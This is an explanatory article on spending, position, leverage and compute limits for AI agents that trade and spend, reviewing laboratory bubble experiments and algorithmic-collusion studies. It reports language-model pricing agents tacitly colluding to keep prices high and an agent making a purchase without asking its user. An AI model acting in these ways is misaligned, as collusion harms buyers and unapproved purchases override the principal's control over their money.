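# Budget and position limits on AI agents that trade and spend

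## What budget and position limits are, and what they are meant to prevent

A budget limit caps the money that an agent can hold or spend, in total or over a period such as a month. A position limit caps how much of one asset or contract an agent can hold. Exchanges and trading firms have long imposed such limits on human traders. Companies now offer similar controls for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model, usually a large language model, to choose their actions. A limit gives an agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, some protection even when nobody can predict what the agent will do.

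The American broker Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an agent to a trading account and to a virtual credit card. Suppose a small investor does both. The investor also gives the agent a compute allowance, because the agent runs on a language model that the investor pays for by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The trading account, the card and the compute allowance each have a different kind of limit.

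### The kinds of limit

The investor deposits $2,000 in the trading account, and Robinhood gives the agent access to only that money. The deposit is a budget limit on capital, which is a stock in the accounting sense, an amount that exists at one moment. If the investor sets the card's limit at $500 a month, that limit caps a flow, an amount per unit of time, and the allowance renews each month. Over a year, the agent can spend $6,000 with the card, while the trading account cannot cost the investor more than the original $2,000 unless the investor adds to it.

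An agent's holdings need a limit separate from its budget. Robinhood's announcement describes a cap on the agent's money but none on what it buys, so the agent could put all $2,000 into one company's shares. A position limit of, say, $200 in any one company would prevent that. Like the cap on the agent's money, a position limit restricts an amount held at one time rather than a rate of spending. Large exchanges also use position limits to keep a single trader from holding enough of a contract to manipulate its price.

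Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by the investor's own funds. An agent that adds $2,000 of borrowed money to its own $2,000 can hold $4,000 of shares, at a leverage of 2. A leverage cap limits this ratio, which changes with share prices, so an agent can meet the cap one day and exceed it the next without placing an order. If the shares lose 10% of their value, the agent holds $3,600 of shares against $1,600 of its own funds, and its leverage rises to 2.25.

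An order limit caps the size or rate of single orders or payments, with a check before each one goes through. Robinhood's card has something similar. According to The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money*, customers can require their approval for every purchase, or only for those above an amount they choose. A cap on size alone doesn't limit the total an agent holds or spends, since fifty payments of $100 still come to $5,000. The sample card in *Issuing for agents*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, has both a $100 cap per purchase and a $1,000 cap per month. The guide also suggests checking for an unusual number of transactions in a short window. A daily cap prevents an agent from spending the whole month's money in the first minute, which a monthly cap allows.

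Limits on access to resources apply the same ideas to computing. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets out how much of the company's Claude models a customer can use. The first standard tier has a spend cap of $500 a month, and customers also face caps on requests and tokens per minute. These caps all restrict flows, but the cap on how many batch requests can wait in the processing queue restricts a stock. A "ramp limit" restricts how fast a flow can grow by letting a customer's use per minute exceed its recent peak only by a set step. Of all the limits on the example agent, this one addresses runaway growth most directly. Compute caps matter more for agents than for chatbots because agents use much more compute. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports that agentic coding tasks consume about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning and chat about code.

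### Bubbles, collusion and runaway dynamics

These limits are meant to prevent three kinds of failure in a group of agents. One is the price bubble, a sustained stretch of trading well above an asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth from its expected future payments alone. People who buy in a bubble often count on reselling at a still higher price. They need cash to buy, so a cap on cash looks like a natural remedy.

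Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed pairs of language-model agents to maximise a firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating, and the agents could communicate only through prices. Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level, and did so again when the researchers repeated the work with the newer model GPT-5.2. To find a cause, the researchers reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

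In a runaway dynamic, each step prompts another until something outside the process stops it. In a forced-selling spiral, a fall in price pushes borrowers over their leverage caps, they sell to get back under, and their sales lower the price again. In a price war, sellers undercut each other until none makes a profit. Price wars are hard to classify as failures, since buyers gain from them while they last and fear of one can keep collusive prices high, as the experiment by Fish and colleagues suggests. A limit that prevented price wars might remove that threat, or it might remove the undercutting that keeps prices low.

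A single agent can get stuck in a spending loop. Microsoft, in an account of its cost-control system TokenOps, describes runs in which a few hundred model calls cost more than the task was worth, although no single call looks wrong. A check on each payment would approve every call. A monthly cap on the team's account would stop the loop only after it had used up money that the team's other agents needed, and the bill would not show which run caused the overspending.

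### Measuring a bubble

Researchers need a number before they can tell whether a limit has shrunk a bubble. A common choice is relative deviation, the average gap between price and fundamental value, divided by the average fundamental value. Huber, Bindra and Kleinlercher, in *Appendix to 'Design-features of bubble-prone experimental asset markets with a constant FV'*, write it out for T periods with price P and fundamental value FV:

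relative deviation = (1/T) × sum over all periods of (P − FV) / |average FV|

Suppose an asset pays 10 on average at the end of each of four periods and then expires. Its fundamental value is the sum of the expected payments still to come, so it starts at 40 and drops by 10 each period.

| Period | Fundamental value | Price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
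| 4 | 10 | 15 | +5 |
| Average | 25 | 32.5 | +7.5 |

The average gap is 7.5 and the average fundamental value is 25, so relative deviation is 7.5 / 25 = 0.30. Traders overpaid by 30% on average. Dividing by the average value instead of each period's own value keeps the last period from counting too heavily, because the asset is worth little by then and even a small gap would be a large percentage of its value.

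Relative deviation can be near zero even when a market swings from far too cheap to far too expensive, because underpricing in one period cancels overpricing in another. In the example, the low price in period 1 offsets part of the later overpricing. If every gap counts as positive, the average gap is 12.5 and the result is 0.50. A second measure, such as the highest overpricing in any one period, helps prevent misreading. In the example, overpricing peaks in period 3, when the price is twice the fundamental value.

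Whether the example contains a bubble depends on the threshold. In *Machine Spirits*, a study of markets made up of language-model agents, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) count a bubble only when the price stays above five times fundamental value for at least three periods in a row. They note that no definition is generally accepted. By their rule, the four-period path has no bubble, even though the asset is overpriced in three periods. Relative deviation needs no threshold and shows how large the mispricing is. In the experiment with human subjects that they use for comparison, the average relative deviation was 2.40, so prices averaged about 3.4 times fundamental value.

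### Measuring collusion

For sellers the usual yardstick is a collusion index, which places their profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each seller earns when every seller sets the price that is best for itself in a single round, given the others' prices. Monopoly profit is what each would earn if they set prices jointly to maximize their total profit. If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 30, and each seller earns 28, the index is 0.8. The index falls below 0 when sellers earn less than the competitive profit, as they do in a price war.

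Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used this measure on pairs of sellers that ran Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all the learning settings they tried. They also tested sellers that gave little weight to future profit, and so gained little from punishing a rival, and the index dropped as low as 0.16. Even that overstates the collusion, because the sellers had to choose from a fixed list of prices. Rounding up to the nearest listed price could by itself produce a score of about 0.12, so small positive scores are weak evidence of collusion.

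Averaging sellers' scores can also hide which of them gains. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, point out that two sellers with scores of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same average as a pair with −0.1 and 0.3, although one seller in the second pair is losing out to the other. Their version of the index takes the square root of each score (keeping the minus sign), averages the roots and squares the result. This leaves the first pair at 0.10 but lowers the second to about 0.01. Scores from studies that use different averages are not directly comparable.

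Economists disagree about whether high prices alone count as collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only when sellers follow strategies that reward high prices and punish cuts, so that nobody gains by undercutting. They found such strategies in their simulations. Fish and colleagues use it for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) avoids the word because of its legal meaning, and reports a price index on which 0 is the cost of producing one more unit and 1 is the highest price allowed. One of its results supports this caution. UCB, a simple algorithm that learns from its own profit and ignores its rival's price, reached 0.93 against a copy of itself, and it is hard to see how it could have been punishing price cuts. The distinction matters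 for limits because a cap that weakens punishment can help only where punishment keeps prices high.

### Bounding a loss and changing a group

People make two claims for limits. The first, which is much easier to support and needs no experiment, is that a limit bounds the loss a single agent can cause. An agent with $2,000, no borrowed money and no way to get more can lose at most $2,000. Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026) reports that a customer could lose everything through an agent, but "everything" there means the deposit.

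Losses can exceed the deposit if an agent borrows money or sells short. Short selling means selling borrowed shares that the seller must later buy back, and the potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit. Robinhood's agents can trade only shares so far, but the company plans to add options and futures, and some of those contracts can lose more than the trader put in. With a flow limit, the most an agent can spend is the cap multiplied by the number of periods before somebody steps in. Anthropic's monthly spend cap resets at midnight on the first of the month, so a loop that starts late on the last evening of a month can spend two months' allowance in one night.

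Payment systems also let a little spending exceed the limit. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, running totals can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds, and tips and fees that arrive later can take a card over its limit. The excess is small for a person with a card but could be larger for an agent that can place many orders in 30 seconds, though a cap on each purchase helps contain it.

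A spending cap limits how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't prevent unwanted purchases below the cap. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton recounts how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including delivery and tip, without asking the journalist who was using it. Almost any monthly cap would have allowed that purchase. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, nonetheless proposes capping the value and volume of payments from wallets that agents control, and he hopes this would do more than reduce losses. He argues that if money makes agents much more capable, controlling their access to it could be a powerful way to influence their behaviour.

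It is harder to show that limits change how agents behave, especially in a group. Arithmetic cannot establish this, because what a group does often differs from what its members do alone. Saxena and colleagues built markets in which six agents forecast a price that depended largely on their average forecast. Of the six language models they tested, only two produced bubbles when every agent in the market ran the same model. With one agent of each model, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs. Gemini-3-Flash forecast the fundamental value exactly in a market of its own copies, so a regulator who had tested it only that way would have called it safe, but it switched to following the trend when the other five agents did so.

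Bichler and colleagues found a similar gap among sellers. Language-model agents that set one price each period and could see the rival's past prices kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that chose a spread of prices every 25 periods, based on summaries of their own results, moved toward the competitive level. The outcome depended on how the agents' owners had set them up, and auditing the model or its instructions would not have been enough to predict it.

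Neither experiment capped anyone's money or holdings, and a cap could plausibly either steady prices or destabilize them. With less cash, agents that chase a rising price buy less. So do agents that would buy after a price has fallen too far, and in a forced-selling spiral their buying may be the only thing that prevents a crash. The net effect depends on which agents the cap constrains.

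## Cash and price bubbles in laboratory markets

Laboratory markets are the most direct test of whether a cap on cash would make bubbles smaller, because an experimenter can set both the asset's fundamental value and the amount of cash. Real stock markets offer poor evidence because nobody knows for certain what a company is worth, and new money tends to arrive with new technologies and easier credit, so its separate effect is hard to see. Economists have run laboratory markets since the 1980s, mostly with students who trade for small sums of real money.

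### A market that produces bubbles

Williams, Suchanek and Smith introduced the market that most of this work uses in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988). Economists usually call it the Smith, Suchanek and Williams design. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* draws on 33 published articles, 25 working papers and almost 1,600 measurements of bubbles.

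Traders start with different amounts of cash and shares. The market usually runs for 15 periods, and in each one traders post offers to buy and sell, and anyone can accept the best offer, much as on a stock exchange. At the end of each period, every share pays the same random dividend, which averages 24 cents in the version that Porter and Smith describe in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*. After the 15th dividend the shares are worthless, and the traders take home their final cash.

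A share's fundamental value therefore starts at 15 × $0.24 = $3.60 and falls by 24 cents each period. The experimenter announces the current value before every period, so traders don't have to calculate it. Someone who pays $3.00 in period 10, when the six remaining dividends are worth a total of $1.44, can expect a profit only by reselling to another buyer who overpays.

Economic theory predicts no bubble here. In the last period, no sensible buyer pays more than 24 cents. Traders who foresee this won't overpay in period 14 in the hope of reselling, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. The argument requires all traders to trust one another to follow this reasoning.

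In 14 of the 22 original experiments, prices instead formed a bubble and then crashed. Porter and Smith reviewed 72 experiments and found that with inexperienced traders, the price usually reaches two or three times fundamental value, the boom lasts 10 or 11 periods, and traders exchange the whole stock of shares five or six times. By period 15, the price has nearly always fallen back to fundamental value. On their first attempt, corporate managers, small-business owners and professional share dealers did no better than students, and a group of Arizona businesspeople produced one of the most severe bubbles.

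These bubbles can form without a rise in price. Razen, Huber and Kirchler (2016) point out in *Cash Inflow and Trading Horizon in Asset Markets* that the price often stays roughly flat until the second half of trading, while the fundamental value falls. Traders can end up overpaying heavily just by continuing to pay the same price.

### Why the cash-to-asset ratio rises by itself

To compare markets of different sizes, researchers use the cash-to-asset ratio. It is all the cash that traders hold, divided by all the shares valued at fundamental value:

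cash-to-asset ratio = total cash / (number of shares × fundamental value per share)

Suppose each trader starts with 2 shares and $7.20 in cash, and every dividend equals the average of 24 cents. The shares are worth 2 × $3.60 = $7.20 at first, so the ratio starts at 1 but then changes.

| Periods completed | Cash per trader | Value of 2 shares | Cash-to-asset ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.20 | $7.20 | 1 |
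| 5 | $9.60 | $4.80 | 2 |
| 10 | $12.00 | $2.40 | 5 |
| 14 | $13.92 | $0.48 | 29 |

Trading has no effect on these averages, because whatever one trader pays another receives. The whole increase comes from dividends, which add to the cash and reduce the remaining value of the shares. If the ratio of cash to share value starts at 1, it is (T + k) / (T − k) after k of T periods, so most of the rise comes near the end. Cash therefore becomes more plentiful relative to share value even when the experimenter hands out money only once, at the start.

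Noussair and Tucker (2014), in *Cash Inflows and Bubbles in Asset Markets with Constant Fundamental Values*, explain why this could matter. Suppose all traders start out alike, then some become optimistic and the rest want to sell everything they own at fundamental value. At a cash-to-asset ratio of 1, each optimist can buy out one seller, so half of the traders must be optimists to keep the price from falling. At a ratio of 20, one optimist can buy out 20 sellers. To hold the price at twice fundamental value, two-thirds of the traders must be willing buyers at a ratio of 1, but only one in 11 at a ratio of 20.

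In this explanation, cash allows a small optimistic minority to set the price, but it doesn't make anyone optimistic. According to *Pop Psychology*, a journalist's account of these experiments, a crash starts when momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising, run out of money.

### Experiments that change the amount of cash

Caginalp, Porter and Smith (1998), in *Initial cash/asset ratio and asset prices*, varied the cash and shares that traders started with. Groups of nine traded for 15 periods. The share paid a single dividend at the end, so its fundamental value stayed flat and no dividends added to traders' cash during trading. Prices were higher in the markets that began with more cash than in those that began with more shares, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was clearest at the start and shrank toward the end.

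Higher prices aren't necessarily a bubble, though. The comparison is between cash-rich and share-rich markets, so part of the gap may come from prices that were too low in the share-rich ones. A later experiment by Smith, Van Boening and Wellford also used a single final dividend, and bubbles essentially disappeared. Deck, Porter and Smith (2014), in *Double Bubbles In Assets Markets With Multiple Generations*, regard using a single final dividend as the easiest and most effective way to prevent a bubble in this kind of market. They also note that it both stops the flow of cash and directs traders' attention to the final payment.

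Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl (2011), in *Thar she bursts*, tested the effects of cash flow and falling value separately. Some of their markets had a falling fundamental value and others a constant one. In each type, the ratio of cash to asset value either stayed at 1 or rose from 1 to 19 over ten periods, as it would in the standard design. To hold the ratio at 1 while the value fell, they paid dividends into a separate account and took cash away from the traders.

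| | Ratio stays at 1 | Ratio rises from 1 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| **Falling value** | Prices often wrong, but not too high on average | Prices too high |
| **Constant value** | Prices close to value | Prices close to value |

Limiting cash removed the overpricing on average when the asset's fundamental value fell over time, although prices in individual periods were still far from that value. Having 19 times as much cash made no difference when the fundamental value was constant. The second result weakens the case for capping cash, because few real assets lose value on a fixed schedule.

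Noussair and Tucker suspected that the extra cash had come too late. They repeated the two constant-value conditions and added a third, with 112 students in all. The asset was worth 50 units of experimental money in every period. It paid a dividend of 5 or cost its owner 5, with equal probability, and returned 50 at the end. In the new condition, the ratio of cash to asset value was 20 from the first period to the last, so ten traders shared 400,000 units of cash instead of 20,000.

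The two repeated conditions again produced prices close to fundamental value. With a ratio of 20 throughout, prices in all five markets were at or above fundamental value in every period, and from period 6 onward they averaged at least 50% above it. Cash does raise prices when fundamental value is constant, at least if there is plenty of it early on.

The payment schedule in the gradual condition helps show why timing matters. The ratio was only 3 when period 6 began, and more than half of the added cash arrived after period 9, with one period left to trade. Speculators need time to resell, and an asset about to pay out exactly 50 is a poor target for speculation. Traders are also most likely to misunderstand the asset in the early periods, when those in the gradual condition had little money to act on their mistakes.

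Razen and colleagues tested timing more directly, with 288 students in 36 markets. Their asset paid either 30 or 80 at the end, so its fundamental value was 55, and each trader knew only one of the two possible payments. In half of the markets, traders received extra cash in periods 3, 5 and 7, which raised the ratio from 3 to 15. Markets lasted 8 or 14 periods, so the long ones left plenty of time to speculate after the last of the extra cash arrived. The table gives average overpricing, measured by relative deviation.

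| | 8 periods | 14 periods |
|---|---|---|
| **No added cash** | 28% | 64% |
| **Added cash** | 18% | 189% |

Extra cash did not raise prices in the short markets. In the long markets, overpricing was about three times as high with extra cash, but the difference was not statistically significant because the nine markets with added cash split into two groups. Five had large bubbles, with peak prices from 147 to 928 for an asset worth 55, while the other four stayed fairly calm.

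Bubbles formed in five of the nine long markets with added cash and in one of the nine without it, but so few markets provide only limited evidence. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 5% of the time according to one standard test, and 13% of the time according to a test meant for small samples. Among the markets with added cash, traders in the five that had bubbles were also more willing to take risks, on average, than traders in the four that did not. So the same cash, timing and rules can give very different results depending on who is trading, and a cap that worked with one group might fail with another.

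Deck and colleagues had cash enter and leave during a single 25-period market with three groups of six traders. The first group traded in periods 1 to 10, the second in periods 6 to 20 and the third in periods 16 to 25. New traders brought cash but no shares, and departing traders took their cash with them. With average dividends, the arrival of the second group almost tripled the cash in the market.

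Prices began below fundamental value in all four sessions, which had 72 students in total. Prices rose after the second group arrived, forming a bubble in three sessions. All four sessions had a bubble after the third group arrived. Plotted over time, overpricing made a rough M, which would be very unlikely if prices had moved at random.

But other things changed along with the cash. Newcomers had no shares, so they had a reason to buy besides having money. Traders about to leave had a strong reason to sell, because the experimenter took any shares they still held without paying for them. Deck and colleagues acknowledge that both motives may have contributed. The timing supports this explanation, because the first bubble was already collapsing in period 10, while the first group's cash was still in the market.

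Results from longer markets fit the cash explanation less well. Deck and colleagues describe six experiments by Lahav that each ran for 200 periods, with dividends adding cash throughout. Bubbles formed at irregular times, and some crashed and restarted with no apparent outside cause. If cash alone drove prices, overpricing should have grown as the cash accumulated.

### Confusion about value

The main rival explanation is that traders misunderstand the asset. A share that loses value on a schedule is unusual, and many of the traders in a questionnaire by Kirchler and colleagues expected the value to stay constant. Traders with that belief would keep paying $3.60 for a share whose value had fallen to $1.20, which would produce the flat prices and late crash common in the standard market.

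Kirchler and colleagues also tried describing the asset to traders as stock in a "depletable gold mine", which makes it obvious that its value must fall. *Interest on Cash, Fundamental Value Process, and Bubble Formation* (Giusti, Jiang and Xu, 2014) reports that this was enough to eradicate the bubbles. Changing the description did not remove any cash, so abundant cash can't be sufficient for a bubble.

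Deck and colleagues summarise an experiment by Lei, Noussair and Plott in which each participant could only buy or only sell. Buyers could not hope to profit by reselling, yet prices stayed above fundamental value in all three sessions. The buyers who overpaid had misjudged what the shares were worth to them.

Better information doesn't always prevent bubbles, however. Traders in the market with arriving and departing groups produced bubbles even though they had answered quiz questions about the falling value and their screens displayed it in every period. Huber, Bindra and Kleinlercher (2019), in *Design-features of bubble-prone experimental asset markets with a constant FV*, also found bubbles and crashes when the value didn't fall. In their 35 markets, 280 students traded an asset worth 28 units in every period, while dividends, interest and regular payments raised the cash-to-asset ratio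 from 1 to about 10.

In nine of those markets, Huber and colleagues gave traders a table of the fundamental value and had them enter the correct figure for each period before trading began. Knowing the value was evidently not enough to make people trade at it, since median overpricing was still 36%. In nine markets without this training it was 47%, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

Huber and colleagues got a larger effect simply by drawing the price near the top of the chart, so that it looked high. Median overpricing among traders without the training fell to 17%. People with a firm idea of what a share was worth would presumably have ignored the chart's scale, so confusion seems to have played some part even when the value was constant. The experiment can't show how large a part cash played, because the ratio rose in all 35 markets.

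Giusti and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, that traders get confused when the dividend and the trend in value point in opposite directions. They paid interest on cash in some markets and charged fees on it in others, which let them test new combinations of dividends and trends in value. When shares paid dividends, prices rose well above fundamental value if that value was falling, but stayed close to it if it was rising. When shares cost money to hold and their value fell, prices were slightly too low on average.

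Their results fit the cash explanation about as well. Positive dividends add to traders' cash and a falling value makes the shares worth less, so this combination is the one that raises the cash-to-asset ratio. In the other two conditions, cash and share value moved in the same direction. An experiment would have to hold the ratio fixed to distinguish between the explanations.

Kirchler and colleagues held the ratio of cash to share value constant while the value fell. Traders still priced the shares badly, as one would expect if they were confused, but without the extra cash they did not overprice them on average. Confusion seems to account for many of the pricing errors, while cash seems to determine how far buyers can push prices above value. If so, a cap on cash could shrink a bubble without making prices accurate.

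### Experience, and what undoes it

Traders who repeat the same market usually learn, and price bubbles shrink. Porter and Smith measured amplitude, the size of price swings relative to fundamental value. It averaged 1.21 among newcomers, 0.75 among traders who had taken part once before, and 0.10 among those who had taken part twice. The second figure comes from only four markets and the third from only three, but the decline is large. Prices end up close to fundamental value even though dividends still add cash in every period.

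Experience appears to work partly by changing how people expect others to behave. Deck and colleagues paid traders who were waiting to enter the market, or had already left it, for accurate forecasts of the next price. Before trading, people relied heavily on the last price and ignored fundamental value, but after trading they used both.

This learning can fail when market conditions change. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) ran 28 sessions to test whether they could bring bubbles back. After traders' prices had settled at fundamental value, they greatly increased both the cash and the uncertainty about dividends, and a bubble formed. Other groups traded repeatedly under the new conditions and still showed traces of a tendency to form bubbles in the third session.

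Hussam and colleagues changed cash and dividends together, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of more cash. They conclude that experience protects a market against bubbles only while conditions stay within a familiar range. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) doubt even this limited protection in their experimental paper *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*.

An AI agent might gain less from experience than a student does. Learning in these experiments depended on the same people trading together again in the same market. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one, or whose owner replaces the underlying model every few months, may remain inexperienced however long it trades. If so, a cash cap would be more useful among AI agents than among experienced people. This is an inference from how agents work, since every trader in these experiments was human.

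### Capping the market's cash and capping each trader's

These experiments changed the total amount of cash in a market. A budget limit on an AI agent is closer to capping what one trader can hold while leaving the total unchanged, which none of the experiments did.

The closest evidence comes from four markets where every trader started with the same cash and the same number of shares. In the standard design these amounts differ, and some economists thought traders bid up the price while evening out their holdings. Porter and Smith report that equal starting amounts had no significant effect. Average amplitude was 1.87, against 1.21 in the standard markets, so spreading the same money more evenly did not restrain prices, and if anything the bubbles were larger.

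A limit on each agent's cash restrains total cash only if the number of agents is also limited. Suppose a small market contains shares worth $20,000 and each agent may bring at most $2,000 in cash. If ten agents bring the maximum, the ratio of cash to share value is 1. If another 190 agents join and do the same, the cash rises to $400,000 and the ratio to 20, the level at which Noussair and Tucker found bubbles in every market. The limit still protects each owner by capping an agent's cash loss at $2,000, but it no longer protects the price from a bubble.

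The form of the limit matters too. A fixed deposit resembles starting cash, while a budget that renews every month resembles the payments that Razen and colleagues made during trading. Each renewal adds to the money available to buy the same shares, unless the agent spends it elsewhere. So do dividends that stay in the trading account. An agent's owner could do something similar to what Kirchler and colleagues did to hold down the ratio, by having dividends paid into a bank account that the agent can't use. This would make little difference to prices if done for one agent, but it might if done for all the agents in a market.

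The laboratory results apply most readily to small or closed markets, such as an internal market in which a firm's agents bid for computing time and the firm issues all the money. The operator of such a market could limit the total cash directly, and the experiments suggest doing so from the start, before a boom develops. Nobody can set the cash-to-asset ratio of a large stock exchange as an experimenter does, because investors can move money in from elsewhere and many can borrow. Fundamental value is also uncertain there. A company that caps its own customers' agents controls only a small fraction of the cash that could buy a share.

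Individual caps might still help in a way that these experiments did not test. A single optimistic agent that holds most of the cash can bid up the price alone. If the same cash is divided among 100 agents, many of them must make the same mistake to have the same effect. This protects well against bubbles when the agents judge value independently, but much less when they are copies of one model with the same instructions, because whatever leads one to overpay is likely to affect the others.

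## Limits on holdings and borrowing in laboratory markets

A position limit forces wide ownership however much cash each trader has. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues tested one in a laboratory market in *Can Concentration Control Policies Eliminate Bubbles?* (2012), published in final form as *Asset-holdings caps and bubbles in experimental asset markets* (2014). The idea came from Chinese housing policy: in 2010 Beijing limited local families to two homes and other families to one to try to cool house prices. Chinese authorities also raised down payments, so the cap's effect on the housing market can't be separated from the effect of that change.

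### Capping what each trader can hold

Lugovskyy and colleagues first looked at 24 markets of the standard Smith, Suchanek and Williams design without a cap. Bubbles tended to be larger where one or two traders had bought a large part of the shares in the first few periods. That correlation doesn't prove that a cap would help, since heavy early buying might only reflect general optimism.

They then compared 22 markets, each with 7 to 12 students. Every trader started with 10 shares and 10,000 units of experimental money, and a share's fundamental value fell from 360 to 24 over 15 periods. Traders could not borrow or sell short. Eleven markets had no cap on shareholdings. Five capped each trader at 18 shares throughout, and the other six lifted that cap at the start of period 9.

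The researchers counted a bubble if the average price was at least 30% above fundamental value for five periods in a row, and a "negative bubble" if it was at least 30% below for five periods in a row.

| | Markets | Bubbles | Negative bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No cap** | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| **Permanent cap** | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Cap until period 9** | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The permanent cap replaced one pricing error with another, while the temporary cap avoided both. With so few markets, the evidence that the permanent cap caused the new error is stronger than the evidence that it reduced bubbles. The new error appeared in 4 of 5 markets with the permanent cap and 0 of 11 comparison markets. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 0.3% of the time. Bubbles appeared in 1 of 5 markets with the permanent cap and 6 of 11 comparison markets,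 a difference that chance alone would match or exceed about 30% of the time.

Pooling the two capped groups strengthens the case that the cap prevented bubbles, and is reasonable because both traded under the same limit for the first eight periods. Bubbles formed in 1 of the 11 capped markets and 6 of the 11 uncapped ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Overpricing also lasted longer without a cap. In the median uncapped market, prices stayed at least 30% too high for six periods in a row, compared with none in the median market under either cap, and both differences were statistically significant. The permanent cap didn't significantly reduce the number of trades, so it did not work simply by stopping people from trading.

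The researchers chose the cap of 18 shares after seeing the results from the uncapped markets. The largest holder had passed 18 shares by the end of period 3 in all six uncapped markets with bubbles, but in only two of the five calm ones. A lower cap would have constrained most of the calm markets, and a higher one would have left some of the markets with bubbles unconstrained. Someone setting a limit for a new market of AI agents has no such results to work from, and the experiment doesn't show how a badly chosen cap would perform.

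### How the cap changes the price

Suppose nine traders hold 18 shares between them. Each share has a fundamental value of 360, but the traders' estimates of it are 560, 540, 480, 430, 390, 370, 350, 310 and 280. If each trader can afford nine shares, the two most optimistic can own all 18. The price then settles between 480 and 540, where the third most optimistic trader would rather sell and the second still wants to hold.

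If each trader can hold at most 3 shares, at least six traders must be willing to hold the 18 shares. The sixth trader won't pay more than 370, so the price has to fall to between 350 and 370. The two optimists no longer set the price, even though nobody has changed their mind or lost any cash.

By the same arithmetic, the cap can stop bargain hunters from correcting a price that is too low. Suppose a scare leads seven of the nine traders to value a share at 200, while the other two still value it correctly at 360. Without a cap, those two could buy every share and bid the price up to as much as 360. The cap limits them to six shares between them, so the other 12 must stay with traders who value them at 200, and the price stays near 200.

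The smallest possible number of holders is the number of shares divided by the cap. A nine-trader market in the experiment had 90 shares and a cap of 18, so at least five traders had to hold shares. If the nine are ranked by optimism, the fifth is the median trader. A cap of that size therefore shifts influence over the price from the most optimistic traders to the median trader, which improves the price only if the median trader is closer to the truth.

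Trading records fit this explanation. In one uncapped market, a student who had started with 10 shares held 43 by period 3. Under the permanent cap, low prices in the second half attracted new buyers, and an average of 2.2 traders per market built up large holdings for the first time, compared with one per market in the other two conditions. They soon reached the cap too. When the researchers removed the cap at period 9, the earlier large holders could buy again, and prices stayed close to fundamental value.

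Lugovskyy and colleagues suggest that regulators impose caps when prices jump and lift them when prices drop sharply. They didn't test that rule, since their temporary cap ended on a fixed date. The rule would also be hard to apply in a real market, where a sharp drop may be the end of a bubble.

A position limit set in money rather than shares would make part of this adjustment automatically. Under a $200 limit on one company's shares, an agent could hold two shares at $100, four at $50 or eight at $25, so bargain hunters would have more room to buy as the price fell. That might reduce the underpricing that came with the permanent cap, although the experiment used only a cap in shares.

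The cap in the example works because traders disagree. Both it and a cap on each agent's cash would therefore help less among AI agents that tend to make the same mistakes. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found that language-model agents varied less in their trading strategies than people did. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model trading systems, warns that similar training data and reasoning may push agents toward the same strategies.

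A cap on holdings also does little to prevent inflated prices in a market with many optimists. In the example, six optimists who hold 3 shares each can support an inflated price as well as two who hold 9 each.

### Borrowing to buy

Traders who can't borrow eventually run out of cash. Buying on margin, which means borrowing against shares to buy more, relaxes that limit most when prices are high, because the shares then support a larger loan.

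Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2020), in *Testing market regulations in experimental asset markets*, added margin buying to the standard design, with nine students and 18 shares in each market. Traders could borrow as long as their debt was no more than half the market value of their shares, a leverage cap of 2. If a falling price pushed someone past that limit, the computer blocked their trading and sold their shares until they met the requirement again.

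In the researchers' example, a trader has 300 in cash and five shares priced at 400. The trader buys three more for 1,200 and now owes 900 against shares worth 3,200, a debt ratio of 28%. If the price drops to 180, the shares are worth 1,440 and the ratio rises to 63%. The computer must sell two shares, if it can get 180 for each, to bring the debt down to 540 and the ratio to 50%.

The researchers also ran versions with short selling. The table gives average overpricing, measured by relative deviation, for students in their first market.

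| | No borrowing | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| **No short selling** | 22% | 72% |
| **Short selling** | 7% | 51% |

Borrowing raised prices both with and without short selling. The effect was clearest in the markets with short selling, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 6% in the markets without it. When the same groups traded a second time, overpricing in the markets without short selling fell to 30% with borrowing and 5% without borrowing. In the markets with short selling, it fell to 31% and zero. The evidence for a difference was weaker this second time.

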